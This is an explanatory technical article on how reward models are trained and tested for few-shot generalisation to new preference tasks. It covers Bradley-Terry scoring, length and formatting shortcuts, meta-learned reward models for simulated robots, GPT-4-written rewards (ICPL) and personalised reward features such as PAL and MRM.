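# Evaluating how reward models generalise to new preference tasks from a few examples

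## Reward models, preference tasks and what counts as novel

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and estimates, as a single number, how much people would like the response. It is very hard to write a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they like better. Chatbot developers therefore collect these comparisons, train a reward model on them, and then adjust the chatbot by trial and error so that its answers score higher. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers also use reward models to filter training data and to pick the highest-scoring of several answers a chatbot has written to the same question.

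Training a reward model usually takes many comparisons of one kind. *GRAM* (2025), a paper on reward models that generalise across tasks, uses a summarisation dataset of 92,000 examples and a harmlessness dataset of 42,000. Few-shot evaluation tests whether a model can pick up a different preference from only five or ten comparisons. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses and a label for the preferred one. A preference task is a set of such pairs whose labels all come from one criterion ("the shorter answer wins"), one person or one goal. The task is novel if that criterion, person or goal was absent from training. In a few-shot test, the tester gives the model a few labelled examples from a novel task, then checks it on query pairs from the same task with the labels hidden. A zero-shot test leaves out the examples.

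### Learning from comparisons

Most reward models rest on a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the score of response A to some prompt, and r(B) for the score of response B to the same prompt. Then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(r(A)) turns the right-hand side into 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))), so the prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, and a score of 3.2 has no meaning without another score to compare it with.

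Training looks for scores that make the recorded choices probable. For a pair in which the person chose A, the loss is

loss = −ln P(A preferred to B) = ln(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

and the training program changes the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, to bring the average loss down. Suppose r(A) = 2 and r(B) = 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39, exp(1) about 2.72, and the model gives A a probability of 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. If the person did choose A, the loss is 0.31. If the person chose B, it is 1.31, and the correction is larger as well. Its size is proportional to the probability that the model gave to the wrong answer, 0.73 in this case against 0.27 in the other.

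A reward model trained with this formula can mispredict the preferences of people with unusual tastes. Suppose 70 people out of 100 prefer A and 30 prefer B. The loss is lowest when the model's probability for A is 70%, which means a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. The model then ranks A above B for all 100 people and is wrong about 30 of them. More data of the same sort will not help those 30, because r takes in only a prompt and a response and so cannot distinguish between people. Such disagreement also limits the accuracy that any model can reach. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) puts this limit at 60 to 70% on older test sets from Anthropic and OpenAI.

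### Three kinds of judge

To build the simplest kind of reward model, developers take a language model, replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single score, and train the result on preference pairs. An implicit reward model keeps the original layer, and its score for a response depends on how much more probable training has made that response. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds on identical data and found the implicit kind more sensitive to exact wording.

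A language-model judge is a general language model prompted to choose the better response or to rate each response separately. It needs no preference data of its own, and a tester can describe the criterion in words.

The third kind is a model adapted with labelled examples. The developer can continue training on the new pairs, which stores the new preference in the weights and usually means keeping a separate set of weights (or part of one) for each task. Alternatively, in-context learning puts the examples in the prompt ahead of the query and leaves the weights unchanged. *Relic* (2025), on reward models for Indic languages, retrieves relevant examples, places them before the test prompt and scores the response as usual. Removing the examples restores the original model, so a tester can easily run the same model with and without them. Meta-learning, which is training on many tasks so that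 a new one needs few examples, can prepare a model for either method. Some methods instead alter the network's internal activations, without changing the weights or the prompt's wording. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) is the main example.

The label "few-shot" can be misleading. *GFRIEND* (2025) uses it in its title but trains on about 3,000 samples, and *GRAM* adapts to a new task with 1,000 to 3,000. Those numbers are small compared with 92,000, but no chatbot user will label 3,000 pairs.

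### Accuracy and chance

Pairwise accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher. Random guessing gets 50%. Best-of-N accuracy is the share of cases in which the model scores the right response highest among N. Random guessing then gets 1/N, or 25% with four responses. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2* in this four-response format, partly to widen the gap between strong models' scores and chance.

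Pairwise accuracy and best-of-four accuracy can differ widely for the same models. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 models on 1,097 sets of four responses. The highest pairwise accuracy was 69.97%, about 20 points above chance, and the highest best-of-four accuracy was 49.27%, about 24 points above chance. To rank the right response first, a model has to win three comparisons. If these were independent, winning each 70% of the time would give a best-of-four accuracy of about 34%. The observed figure is higher because the comparisons share the right response and mistakes cluster in the hard cases.

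Chance levels also depend on how ties are scored. Razin and colleagues count a tie as half a success, while Zhou and Li's formula counts it as a failure. A judge that gave every response 7 out of 10 would therefore score 50% under the first rule and 0% under the second. Counting ties as failures is a likely reason why a small Qwen model that rated responses one at a time in *RMGAP* scored 43.77% pairwise, below the 50% expected from a coin flip. The same model scored 58.23% when it saw the responses as a list.

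### Four kinds of novelty

"Generalisation" can refer to success on any of four sorts of new data, and they differ a great deal in difficulty.

New prompts are the mildest kind of novelty. The developer sets aside part of the dataset before training and tests the reward model on it afterwards, so the subject, labellers and criterion stay the same.

One kind of novelty is a new subject area, as when a model trained on maths problems has to judge computer code. Razin and colleagues trained scoring models on maths solutions, starting from six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Average accuracy was 97.1% on held-out maths pairs but 50.5%, about chance, on chat and code. Models trained on general chat data transferred better, scoring 75.2% on held-out chat and 62.1% on maths and code, though their chat accuracy fell to 66.5% when GPT-4.1 paraphrased or translated the responses. The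 maths result doesn't isolate the effect of a new subject, because going from maths to chat also changes the criterion from "correct" to something closer to "good overall". Real datasets often mix kinds of novelty like this. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) moved models between datasets all intended to measure helpfulness, or all harmlessness, and even there the prompts, response styles and labelling rules changed together. Models that did well on held-out pairs from their own dataset often transferred poorly to another.

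A new person labels familiar material differently. For example, one reader wants a diagnosis explained in technical terms and another wants it in lay terms. Test results for a new person can be misleading, though, because people agree on a lot. If a new reader sides with the majority on 80% of pairs, a model that has perfectly learned the majority's preferences scores 80% on that reader without having learned anything about them.

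Last comes a new criterion, which may turn an old one upside down. *RMGAP* has a clear example in its four definitions of "armed robbery". For somebody who asks for a precise legal definition, the terse and highly formal response is the right one. For somebody preparing a community safety workshop for teenagers, the right one is chatty and long, and the legal definition has become a wrong answer. (Here the request itself states what is wanted. In a few-shot test the labelled examples have to convey it.)

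Success on new prompts does not guarantee success when the criterion is reversed. A scoring model with no input for the criterion always ranks a given pair the same way. If it gets 90% under "more detail is better", it gets 10% on the same pairs under "less detail is better", leaving ties aside. Raising its score on the old task to 95% would lower its score on the new one to 5%. *RMGAP* builds in such reversals by making each of four responses right for one request and wrong for the other three. A model that ignored the request would therefore score exactly 50% pairwise and 25% best-of-four, however well it judged general quality.

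### Shortcuts

If people chose the more accurate answer in each of 1,000 pairs, and that answer was always the longer one, then "pick the more accurate answer" and "pick the longer answer" both fit every label. Length is much easier to compute. The training loss can't distinguish the two rules, and neither can a held-out test on pairs from the same source, where both score 100%. Distinguishing them requires pairs in which the more accurate answer isn't always longer. On such pairs, the length rule scores 50% if length is unrelated to accuracy and 0% if the more accurate answer is always shorter.

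The length rule is a shortcut because it gives the right label in a dataset without tracking the preference that the tester cares about. The term comes from work on image recognition and other uses of neural networks. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always in the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures of the same kind, but it did no better than guessing once the shapes moved, because it had learned to use their location. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, applied the idea to reward models, where the main suspected shortcuts were long-windedness, an agreeable tone and flattery.

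Real preference data also favour longer responses, though less strongly than the toy set. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) calculated that always picking the longer response would be 55.7% accurate on web questions, 59.6% on technical questions and 63.1% on synthetic dialogues. Their trained reward model reached 61.5% on the web questions, less than six points above the length rule. When they balanced the training pairs by length, accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6% on web questions, from 70% to 61.9% on technical questions and from 80% to 73.1% on synthetic dialogues. Balancing discards pairs, so some of that fall may come from having less data.

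Length is one of several cues. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also measures paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and words shared with the prompt. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), length reveals the preferred response in pairs from Qwen and Gemma models but not in pairs from Olmo 2, where formatting reveals it instead. Test sets contain such cues too. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automatic search for them in *RewardBench 2*, and length and formatting were the main cues it found in the subset on staying on topic.

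Longer answers often contain more, so an effect of length on the score is not always a fault. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work in which suppressing length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failures on prompts where people wanted the longer response. A better test, from *One Bias After Another* (2026), is whether the score changes when length varies and correctness is held fixed. Whether a feature counts as a shortcut therefore depends on the task. If the new criterion is "more detail", for example, the preference is very nearly a preference for length.

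In few-shot tests, an irrelevant feature can also match the labels by chance. Suppose a surface feature, such as bold text, is unrelated to the preference and equally likely to favour either response. With four labelled examples, it has a one in eight chance of matching every label, in one direction or the other. With ten such independent features, the chance that at least one matches is 74%. That chance falls to about 8% with eight examples and is negligible with 3,000. A handful of examples will therefore often fit some irrelevant rule as well as the right one, and the model has to rely on its earlier training to favour the right one.

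### How many pairs a test needs

A measured accuracy is an estimate from a sample. For an accuracy p on n independent pairs, the standard error is sqrt(p(1−p)/n). At 70% on 1,000 pairs, this is about 1.4 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly plus or minus 2.8 points. The smallest subset in RewardBench, the benchmark by Lambert and colleagues, has only 28 pairs. A measured accuracy of 70% on that subset would have an interval of plus or minus 17 points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be 55%.

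The standard error of 1.4 points assumes that the pairs are independent. Suppose instead that the 1,000 pairs come from 20 people, with 50 pairs each, and that the model's true accuracy varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard error for people in general is then about 2.6 points, and more pairs from the same 20 people would barely reduce it. The choice of labelled examples adds further variation, since a different four might have taught the model something else.

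Comparing a model with itself, with and without examples, takes fewer query pairs. Say a model scores 70% on 1,000 query pairs without examples and 72% with eight of them. The two-point gain is smaller than the margin of error on either figure. If the examples changed the prediction on only 100 pairs, 60 from wrong to right and 40 from right to wrong, then only those 100 pairs show whether the examples helped. A split of 60 to 40 is two standard deviations from even, which is suggestive but not conclusive. A few-shot test has to establish whether the labelled examples changed the model's predictions in the right way. The 72% alone can't establish this, because a model that made no use of the examples could score the same if its predictions already matched most of the new person's preferences.

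## Carrying preference data from earlier tasks to a new one

Preference data from other tasks can improve the earlier training that a few-shot learner relies on. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic tried this and called it preference model pre-training, "preference model" being another name for a reward model. They trained a language model on public data that already had some kind of ranking, such as votes on Stack Exchange and Reddit, then fine-tuned it on the preferences they cared about. The extra stage generally made the model more accurate when the fine-tuning set was small, in comparisons that included sets of 500 and 5,000 pairs. A model that had learned to sort texts into good and bad also transferred better than one that had learned to rank them, perhaps because fine-tuning must first undo some of the tastes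 the ranking model learned from Reddit voters.

Five hundred labels is still a lot to ask of one user. This kind of pre-training also doesn't specifically favour weights that learn quickly, whereas meta-learning does.

### Training for a good starting point

Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine published in 2017, looks for starting weights from which a few steps of training on a new task work well. Write θ for the weights and L for the Bradley-Terry loss. Every training task i has some labelled examples and some query pairs, and the training program knows the labels of both. It first takes a trial step on the labelled examples:

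θ′ᵢ = θ − α × gradient of L(θ, labelled examples of task i)

This is the inner update, and α sets the size of the step. The program then measures the loss of the adjusted weights θ′ᵢ on the query pairs, adds up the losses over several tasks, and changes the original weights:

θ ← θ − β × gradient of the sum over i of L(θ′ᵢ, query pairs of task i)

The outer update, with step size β, moves the starting weights in the direction that would have improved the adjusted weights. The program repeats both updates many times. For a new task, it runs only the inner update.

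A toy case with one weight and two tasks shows the effect. Let the loss be θ²/2 on the first task and 4(θ − 10)² on the second, and let α be 0.1. Ordinary training on both tasks together settles at θ = 8.9, where the two losses add up to 44, and one inner update per task reduces the total to 32. MAML settles at θ = 2.8, where the total before any update is 210, almost five times that of ordinary training, but one update per task reduces it to 11. The second task's loss is steep, so a single step covers most of the distance to its minimum, even from a distant starting point. A MAML-trained model can therefore do badly zero-shot even when the method is working.

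The method can be used for different kinds of tasks. Other researchers have used it to learn starting weights for individual users, or have replaced the inner update with examples in a prompt.

### Robot arms

Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, used MAML to train reward models for robots. A robot that learns by trial and error needs a reward at every step, and writing one by hand is difficult even for a task like opening a door. Their reward model is a small neural network that takes the robot's state and action and outputs a number. To compare two clips of behaviour, each 25 steps long in the main experiments, the program adds up the numbers within each clip and puts the two totals into the Bradley-Terry formula. (Robotics papers call each such comparison a "query", but once somebody has answered it, it is a labelled example.)

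The tasks came from Meta-World, a collection of simulated jobs for a robot arm. Its standard ten-task setting has ten training tasks and five held-out tasks, according to the Farama Foundation's *Benchmark Descriptions*. Hejna and Sadigh changed the split slightly to test on the hardest tasks from PEBBLE, a 2021 method that learns each reward from scratch, and held out six tasks. Each of their ten training tasks had 25 variants with different object and goal positions, and each variant had 6,000 comparisons, for a total of 1.5 million labels. A program computed all the labels from the simulator's reward functions.

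*Comparison of Various Meta-Learning Paradigms in Few-Shot Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Kapnadak, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) is a student project that generated its data with Hejna and Sadigh's code. It lists ten training tasks: basketball, pressing a button from above, opening a door, closing a drawer, inserting a peg, picking and placing, pushing, reaching, sweeping and opening a window. If that list is right, every held-out task closely resembles a training task.

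| Held-out task | Labels used | PEBBLE's original budget | Closest training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window Close | 200 | 4,000 | Opening a window |
| Door Close | 200 | 4,000 | Opening a door |
| Door Unlock | 500 | 10,000 | Opening a door |
| Button Press | 500 | 10,000 | Pressing a button from above |
| Drawer Open | 1,000 | 20,000 | Closing a drawer |
| Sweep Into | 2,500 | 50,000 | Sweeping |

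The labels arrive in batches of 8 to 20 while the robot practises. For labelling, the program mostly picks pairs of clips on which the predictions of three copies of the reward model differ. After each batch, the program resets the reward model to its pre-trained weights and adapts it to all the labels collected so far. The robot then practises with the new rewards.

With these budgets, the robot reached a success rate near 100% on almost all the tasks. It matched a robot trained on the simulator's true reward on every task except Button Press. PEBBLE learned nothing useful from the same number of labels and needed 20 times as many to compete, which is the basis for the claimed 20-fold reduction. Despite this large gain, Zhang, Sobol Mark and colleagues still call the amount of labelling impractical in their Stanford lecture slides, *Meta reward learning; Multimodal rewards*.

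The 20-fold figure also leaves out the 1.5 million labels used for pre-training. Liu, Du and colleagues (2024) object to that number in *PEARL*, a paper on a rival method. Pre-training saved about 93,000 labels across the six tasks. If people had supplied all the pre-training labels, it would take nearly 100 new tasks of this kind to save as many labels as pre-training used. Simulators produce labels without human effort, so the objection matters little for simulated robots. It matters much more for preferences about writing or conversation, where no program can compute the right answer.

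Hejna and Sadigh's experiments only partly separate the contribution of the new task's labels from that of pre-training. One control started from the pre-trained weights but then trained in the ordinary way, without the resets. It generally did better than PEBBLE and worse than the full method, so the starting weights alone account for part of the gain. They also halved the number of labels, and performance hardly changed on Window Close, Door Unlock and Sweep Into. But they didn't test the pre-trained reward model without any labels from the new task, so we can't tell how well the robot would have done with pre-training alone.

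### Real people and a real robot

Hejna and Sadigh tested the method with real people and on a real robot, but the people gave feedback only in simulation. One expert user, who knew the benchmark, gave 64 labels on Window Close and 100 on Door Close. *Sample-Efficient Training for Robots*, a news summary of the work, reports success rates of 100% on Window Close and 95% on Door Close, compared with 10% and 75% for PEBBLE with the same number of labels. Each figure is based on two training runs.

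On a simpler reaching task, four users gave 48 labels for each method, and the meta-learned reward model did better for all four. Its performance began to fall when fewer than 75% of a user's labels agreed with the simulator's reward. The users were therefore expected to convey a goal already built into the simulator, and the experimenters counted any departure from it as an error. The test measures how well the model tolerates noisy labels, not whether it can learn a person's own taste.

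When people gave the preferences, they often saw no difference between the two options in the pairs on which the three copies of the reward model disagreed most. Hejna and Sadigh therefore let users skip such pairs and included a larger share of randomly chosen pairs.

The policies for the real robot, a Franka Panda arm, learned in simulation from computed preference labels, 200 for reaching and 2,000 for pushing a block. The arm then had to reach positions absent from training or push the block to them. The meta-learned version came closer on average than PEBBLE to all four targets. Its average distances were 6.1 and 5.6 cm for the two reaching targets, compared with 10.5 and 12.9 cm for PEBBLE, and 18.8 and 5.6 cm for the two pushing targets, compared with 28.0 and 17.3 cm. But none of its averages met Hejna and Sadigh's thresholds for success, which were 2.5 cm for reaching and 5 cm for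 pushing.

### How new were the held-out tasks?

The objects and most of the motions in the six held-out tasks were familiar from the training tasks. Reaching for a window handle is much the same whether the task is to open or close the window, so a reward model that has learned to reward contact with the handle has already learned much of what either task requires. Closing wasn't new either, since the training tasks listed by Kapnadak and colleagues include closing a drawer.

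The goal did change, though. A reward model that still rewarded an open window would fail at Window Close, so the labels very probably had some effect there. The simulator also hid the exact target positions from the robot, which had to infer them from the reward. This kind of transfer is clearly harder than transfer to new prompts from an old dataset, but much easier than learning a task with unfamiliar objects.

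In the Door Close task, the easy solution is to slam the arm into the door, and PEBBLE made progress that way. The pre-trained reward model instead rewarded grasping the handle first, which is necessary for opening a door but not for closing one. Hejna and Sadigh give this as a case of pre-training constraining the new reward too much. They also expect training from scratch to work better than adapting if the new task is very different from the old ones.

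The new task in their running experiment was even less novel. A simulated cheetah had to run at 1.5 metres per second after the reward model had trained on the ten other speeds from 0.25 to 2.75 in steps of 0.25. The new speed sits between two training speeds, and about 100 labels were enough.

*PEARL* copies preference labels from an old task to a new one, so the new task needs none of its own. It matches four labelled clips from the old task to clips from the new task by comparing the distances between clips. Over eight pairings of Meta-World tasks, the copied labels were right 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Labels copied from Button Press to Window Open were right 87% of the time, even though a button and a window have little in common. Two of the four source clips came from a competent controller and two from random movement, so the method may be transferring little more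 than the difference between purposeful and random movement.

Robots trained on the copied labels with the best version of the method succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 92% for a standard method using true labels. These figures somewhat overstate how well the copied labels work, because the robots learned from recordings that PEBBLE had made using thousands of true labels on the new task. Even so, the copied labels worked well enough that success on a held-out Meta-World task is weak evidence that a model has learned a new preference from its examples. Liu and colleagues also found that the copied labels tended to be less accurate when two tasks were less alike (a correlation of −0.67 over ten pairings), and that the method did worse when the tasks were very different.

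A harder test would use a held-out task that does not closely resemble any training task. Pulling a lever is a reasonable candidate, and Kapnadak and colleagues adapted their reward models to it, with good accuracy at picking the better clip. However, they compared three meta-learning algorithms only with one another, not with a model trained from scratch, so the benefit of the pre-training remains unknown. They also did not train a robot on the resulting rewards.

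### Letting a language model write the reward

*ICPL* (in-context preference learning; Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) replaces preference data from earlier tasks with the knowledge of a language model, whose training covered far more than ten tasks. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the code of the simulated environment, and writes six reward functions as short programs. The system trains a simulated robot on each program and records videos. A person picks the best and worst videos, and the programs that produced them go into the next prompt, together with statistics from the training runs. GPT-4 then writes six more programs. After five rounds, the person picks the best video overall. The method does not update the language model's weights or train a neural reward model.

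Picking the best of six videos takes five comparisons, and picking the worst of the remaining five takes four, so each round takes nine. Five rounds take 45, and the final choice adds four, for a total of 49.

Yu and colleagues tested this on nine simulated tasks: Cartpole, BallBalance, Quadcopter, Anymal (a robot dog), Ant, Humanoid, FrankaCabinet, ShadowHand and AllegroHand. The main experiment used the task's own score in place of a person's judgement. Every method got the same score on the two easiest tasks, Cartpole and BallBalance. On the other seven, ICPL with 49 comparisons beat three conventional methods, including PEBBLE, even when they had 1,500, which is the basis for the claim that ICPL needs over 30 times fewer comparisons. The conventional methods still trailed with 15,000.

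The comparison is uneven because GPT-4 is given the goal in words, while the conventional methods must infer it from labels. ICPL's reported score is also the best of five repetitions of 30 reward functions each, or 150 trained robots. Yu and colleagues say its average scores are also higher than those of the conventional methods.

GPT-4 may also have already been able to write rewards for these tasks. Yu and colleagues checked this with an ablation, which removes part of a system to see what it contributes. In their "OpenLoop" version, GPT-4 writes the same number of reward functions, 30, without feedback. They later ran ICPL with five volunteers on the five tasks that suited human judges. Higher scores are better, and the first column gives the best conventional result at any budget.

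| Task | Conventional, up to 15,000 labels | OpenLoop | ICPL, simulated preferences | ICPL, real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | −0.231 | −0.041 | −0.020 | −0.018 |
| Ant | 9.36 | 9.35 | 12.04 | 11.14 |
| Humanoid | 6.16 | 8.31 | 9.23 | 8.39 |
| ShadowHand | 0.32 | 9.48 | 13.23 | 10.74 |
| AllegroHand | 0.28 | 23.88 | 25.03 | 24.13 |

OpenLoop equals or beats the conventional methods on all five tasks without any preference feedback, so most of the reduction in labels comes from GPT-4's prior training. OpenLoop still needs somebody to choose the best of its 30 robots, though, which would take 29 comparisons by hand. Yu and colleagues conclude that adding preferences improves the results further. With simulated preferences, the evidence for this is reasonable on Ant and ShadowHand, where the gains of 2.7 and 3.8 points exceed the spread between OpenLoop runs. On the other three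 tasks the gains are smaller than that spread.

Even on Ant and ShadowHand, the gain may not come entirely from preferences, because OpenLoop also lacks the training statistics that ICPL puts in its prompts. When Yu and colleagues removed most of those statistics but kept the preferences, the scores on both tasks fell about halfway back to OpenLoop's. When they also removed the worst example, the scores rose again, so the results are considerably noisy. A cleaner control would keep everything else in the prompt and choose the "best" and "worst" videos at random.

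With preferences from real people, the average improvement over OpenLoop was 18%, compared with 27% for simulated preferences. Much of the 18% comes from Quadcopter, where the score improved by 55%, from −0.041 to −0.018, but scores in both conditions vary by about 0.3 between runs. The other four tasks average under 9%. The volunteers' runs used GPT-4o, while the OpenLoop scores came from the older GPT-4, so the change of model could account for some of the improvement on those four tasks.

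Yu and colleagues also designed a task called HumanoidJump, which asks for a humanoid that jumps "like a real human". No simulator score defines a human-like jump, so GPT-4o is less likely to have seen a ready-made reward for it. Early on, the robot typically lifted one leg and pushed off with the other. After feedback from volunteers, it bent both legs and lowered its upper body before jumping, and a clear majority of the people who judged the videos preferred this jump to the OpenLoop version. This is the paper's best evidence that human choices can supply something missing from the written task description, but only two volunteers gave feedback, too few to tell how reliably the method would work for other people.

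## Adapting to a new person by reweighting shared features

People who disagree about an answer often notice the same things in it. One reader wants a shorter answer and another wants a friendlier one, but both can tell which of two answers is shorter and which is friendlier. A reward model can learn these shared qualities from many people. Each person is a separate preference task, and for a new person the model then only has to learn how much each quality counts, which means estimating a few numbers from the labelled examples.

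### From preference pairs to weights

Write phi(x, y) for a list of numbers, called features, that describe response y to prompt x. Write w_u for a list of weights, one per feature, that belongs to person u. The score is

r_u(x, y) = w_u · phi(x, y)

where the dot means "multiply each feature by its weight and add up the results". The features are the same for everyone. If d is the list of feature differences, phi(x, A) − phi(x, B), the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

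P(u prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w_u · d))

This is logistic regression, a standard way of predicting a yes-or-no outcome, with d as the input. Its loss is convex in w_u, so a program fitting the weights can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one.

Suppose there are two features, brevity and warmth, and a new user compares three pairs. The differences between the first and second response are (2, −1), (1, 1) and (−1, 2). The user prefers the first response in the first two pairs but not in the third. With both weights at zero, the model gives every response a 50% chance. The downhill direction for the total loss is therefore half of each difference, with the sign reversed for the third pair:

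0.5 × (2, −1) + 0.5 × (1, 1) − 0.5 × (−1, 2) = (2, −1)

One gradient step of size 0.5 gives w = (1, −0.5). For a query pair with difference (1, 1), the score gap is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the model gives the first response a probability of about 0.62.

These weights rank all three labelled pairs correctly, but so do many others. If the weight on brevity is 1, any weight on warmth between −1 and 0.5 fits the labels, so we can't tell from the examples whether the user likes or dislikes warmth. For a query pair with a difference of (1, 3), the fitted weights give the first response a 0.38 probability of being preferred, while a warmth weight of 0.4, which fits the labels equally well, gives it 0.90. With more features than examples, there are usually weights that fit any set of labels.

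Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, represent this ambiguity by calculating a probability distribution over the weights instead of a single best guess. In simulations that matched the method's own assumptions, its 90% intervals contained the true value 88.9% of the time after 10 comparisons and 89.2% after 25. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) takes another approach and starts from earlier users' preferences. As a safeguard, a second learner does not use their data, and it chooses which pairs to show whenever the first learner no longer predicts past choices better than the second.

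### Learning the features from many raters

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) learns the features from preference pairs instead of choosing them by hand. It replaces the final layer of a small language model, Gemma 1.1 2B, with one that outputs the features, 32 numbers in the main comparison. Each training pair includes an identifier for the rater who labelled it. Training adjusts the features and every rater's weights together, so a feature is useful if it helps to explain how raters differ. For a new person, the method freezes the features and fits only that person's 32 weights.

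Their theoretical analysis explains why the features should come from many people. If m raters label n pairs each, the variance of the measured loss is

(variation within a rater / n + variation between raters) / m

More pairs from the same raters shrink only the first term. For a fixed number of labels, the bound on the error is lowest when each label comes from a newly sampled rater.

The raters in the main experiments were computer programs. Barreto and colleagues defined 13 measurable properties of a response, including its length, the share of its characters that are vowels, the share of its words that are adverbs, and how often it uses synonyms of words in the prompt. Each rater counts every property either for or against a response, which allows 8,192 possible raters, and prefers the response with the higher total. The reward model was not given the 13 properties. It trained on pairs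 from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with about 61,000 training examples, and 60 of these raters labelled the pairs. The test used 500 held-out raters drawn in the same way, with about 100 pairs each.

| Labelled examples from the new rater | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy (chance 50%) | 54.8% | 57.5% | 58.9% | 70.5% | 76.6% | 77.7% | 79.0% |

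An ordinary reward model, trained on the same raters without telling them apart, scored 62.6%. A new rater with five examples or fewer would therefore have been better off with the ordinary model, probably because the new weights start without information about what most raters like. The rise between five and ten examples is oddly steep compared with the steps on either side, and the figure for 30 examples has a margin of error of almost eight points.

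The gain at ten examples is still substantial, and it depends on how the model learned its features. When Barreto and colleagues refitted only the last layer of the ordinary reward model to each new rater, accuracy was practically unchanged at 62.9%. They conclude that features learned without regard to who is judging do not capture the differences between raters. However, that layer has 1,024 weights, which is a lot to fit from ten pairs, so the control doesn't show whether the features were poor or too numerous.

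Barreto and colleagues also tried in-context learning with Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o. They gave each model ten pairs labelled by the new rater, then a query pair in both orders to cancel any bias towards the first response. Accuracy was about 50%. They suggest that the models ignored the examples and applied their default standards for a good answer, which have little to do with features such as vowels and adverbs. To check this, they created a rater whose preferences depend only on helpfulness, as scored by GPT-4. Gemini's accuracy was 63.4% without examples and 62.0% with ten, and GPT-4o's was 63.9% with ten. The models' default standards were useful for predicting this rater's preferences, but the examples did not improve accuracy.

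This is good evidence that the two models did not use the examples, but weak evidence that they couldn't. The prompt told them to judge quality impartially and as objectively as possible. It presented the labelled pairs as earlier ratings that would help them understand the task, and didn't mention that the ratings came from one person whose taste they should predict. Both models also date from 2024. The trained reward model had already seen 60 raters with the same kind of odd taste, while the language models had seen only ten pairs.

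### PAL and its guarantee for unseen users

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes each user as a mixture of K typical users, or prototypes, with non-negative weights that add up to one. In the PAL-B version, each prototype has its own score for a response and the user's score is the weighted average, so the prototypes' scores are the features. In PAL-A, a user is a point in a space of responses, and the user prefers responses closer to that point. For a new user, both versions keep the shared parts fixed and learn only the K weights.

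The paper proves a guarantee for unseen users of PAL-A. Let N be the number of training users, m the number of pairs that the new user labels, and D the length of the list of numbers that represents a response. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the average loss on new users exceeds the best achievable loss by at most about

sqrt((D² + D × K²) / N) + sqrt(K / m)

The first term comes from learning the shared parts from a limited number of people, and the second comes from learning one new person's weights. The second term contains K, the number of prototypes, but not D, so the number of examples a new user must give grows with K, which can be small.

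The proof assumes that the shared map from responses to the space is linear, that new users come from the same distribution as the training users, and that the loss is bounded and changes smoothly with the score. It also assumes that the two responses in each pair are independent, uniformly random points on a sphere, which poorly describes two chatbot answers to the same question. The "best achievable loss" is the lowest loss possible with K prototypes when each user's ideal weights are known. If no mixture of K prototypes describes the population well, the predictions will be bad even though the guarantee holds.

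The bound is also too loose to explain good results from ten examples. If the loss has a slope of at most 1 and the constants are restored, the second term is 1.34 for two prototypes and ten pairs. The loss can't exceed 1. The first term becomes small only when N is much larger than D², which would take well over a million training users for lists of 1,000 numbers. The guarantee is better read as describing how the error shrinks with more data.

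In their main test, Chen and colleagues used ten training users and pairs of Reddit post summaries labelled only by length. Most of the ten users prefer the longer summary, and the others prefer the shorter one. For testing, they took 31 other users, randomly assigned 70% of them to prefer longer summaries and the rest to prefer shorter ones, and relabelled their pairs accordingly. With ten labelled examples per new user, the best PAL model was right 91.6% of the time, compared with 55.3% for P-DPO, an earlier personalisation method. The paper reports this difference as a 36% improvement.

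This task is much easier than it sounds because both of the tastes in the test were also in the training data, so the ten examples only had to show which of the two a new user had. P-DPO treats all new users alike, so it could not use the examples. A rule that always picks the longer summary would score about 70% without any examples, well above P-DPO. The test shows that PAL can identify which of two familiar groups a person belongs to, as expected.

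On real preferences between images, PAL beat the previous best model even with a single prototype, which cannot represent differences between users. Chen and colleagues suspect that the dataset contains little disagreement, because its makers gave the labellers strict instructions.

### Learning the starting weights

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, apply MAML, the method used earlier for robots, to the weights and call the result Meta Reward Modeling (MRM). Its features are two base reward functions computed from the internal representations of Skywork-Reward, an existing reward model. For each training user, a single inner update on 10% of their pairs adjusts only that user's weights, starting from shared weights w_0. The outer update uses the other 90% to improve both w_0 and the base functions. A new user's weights also start from w_0, which represents something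 like an average user's preferences.

MRM gives extra emphasis to users whose loss remains high after the inner update. It multiplies each user's loss L by

1 / (1 + exp(−(L − τ) / γ))

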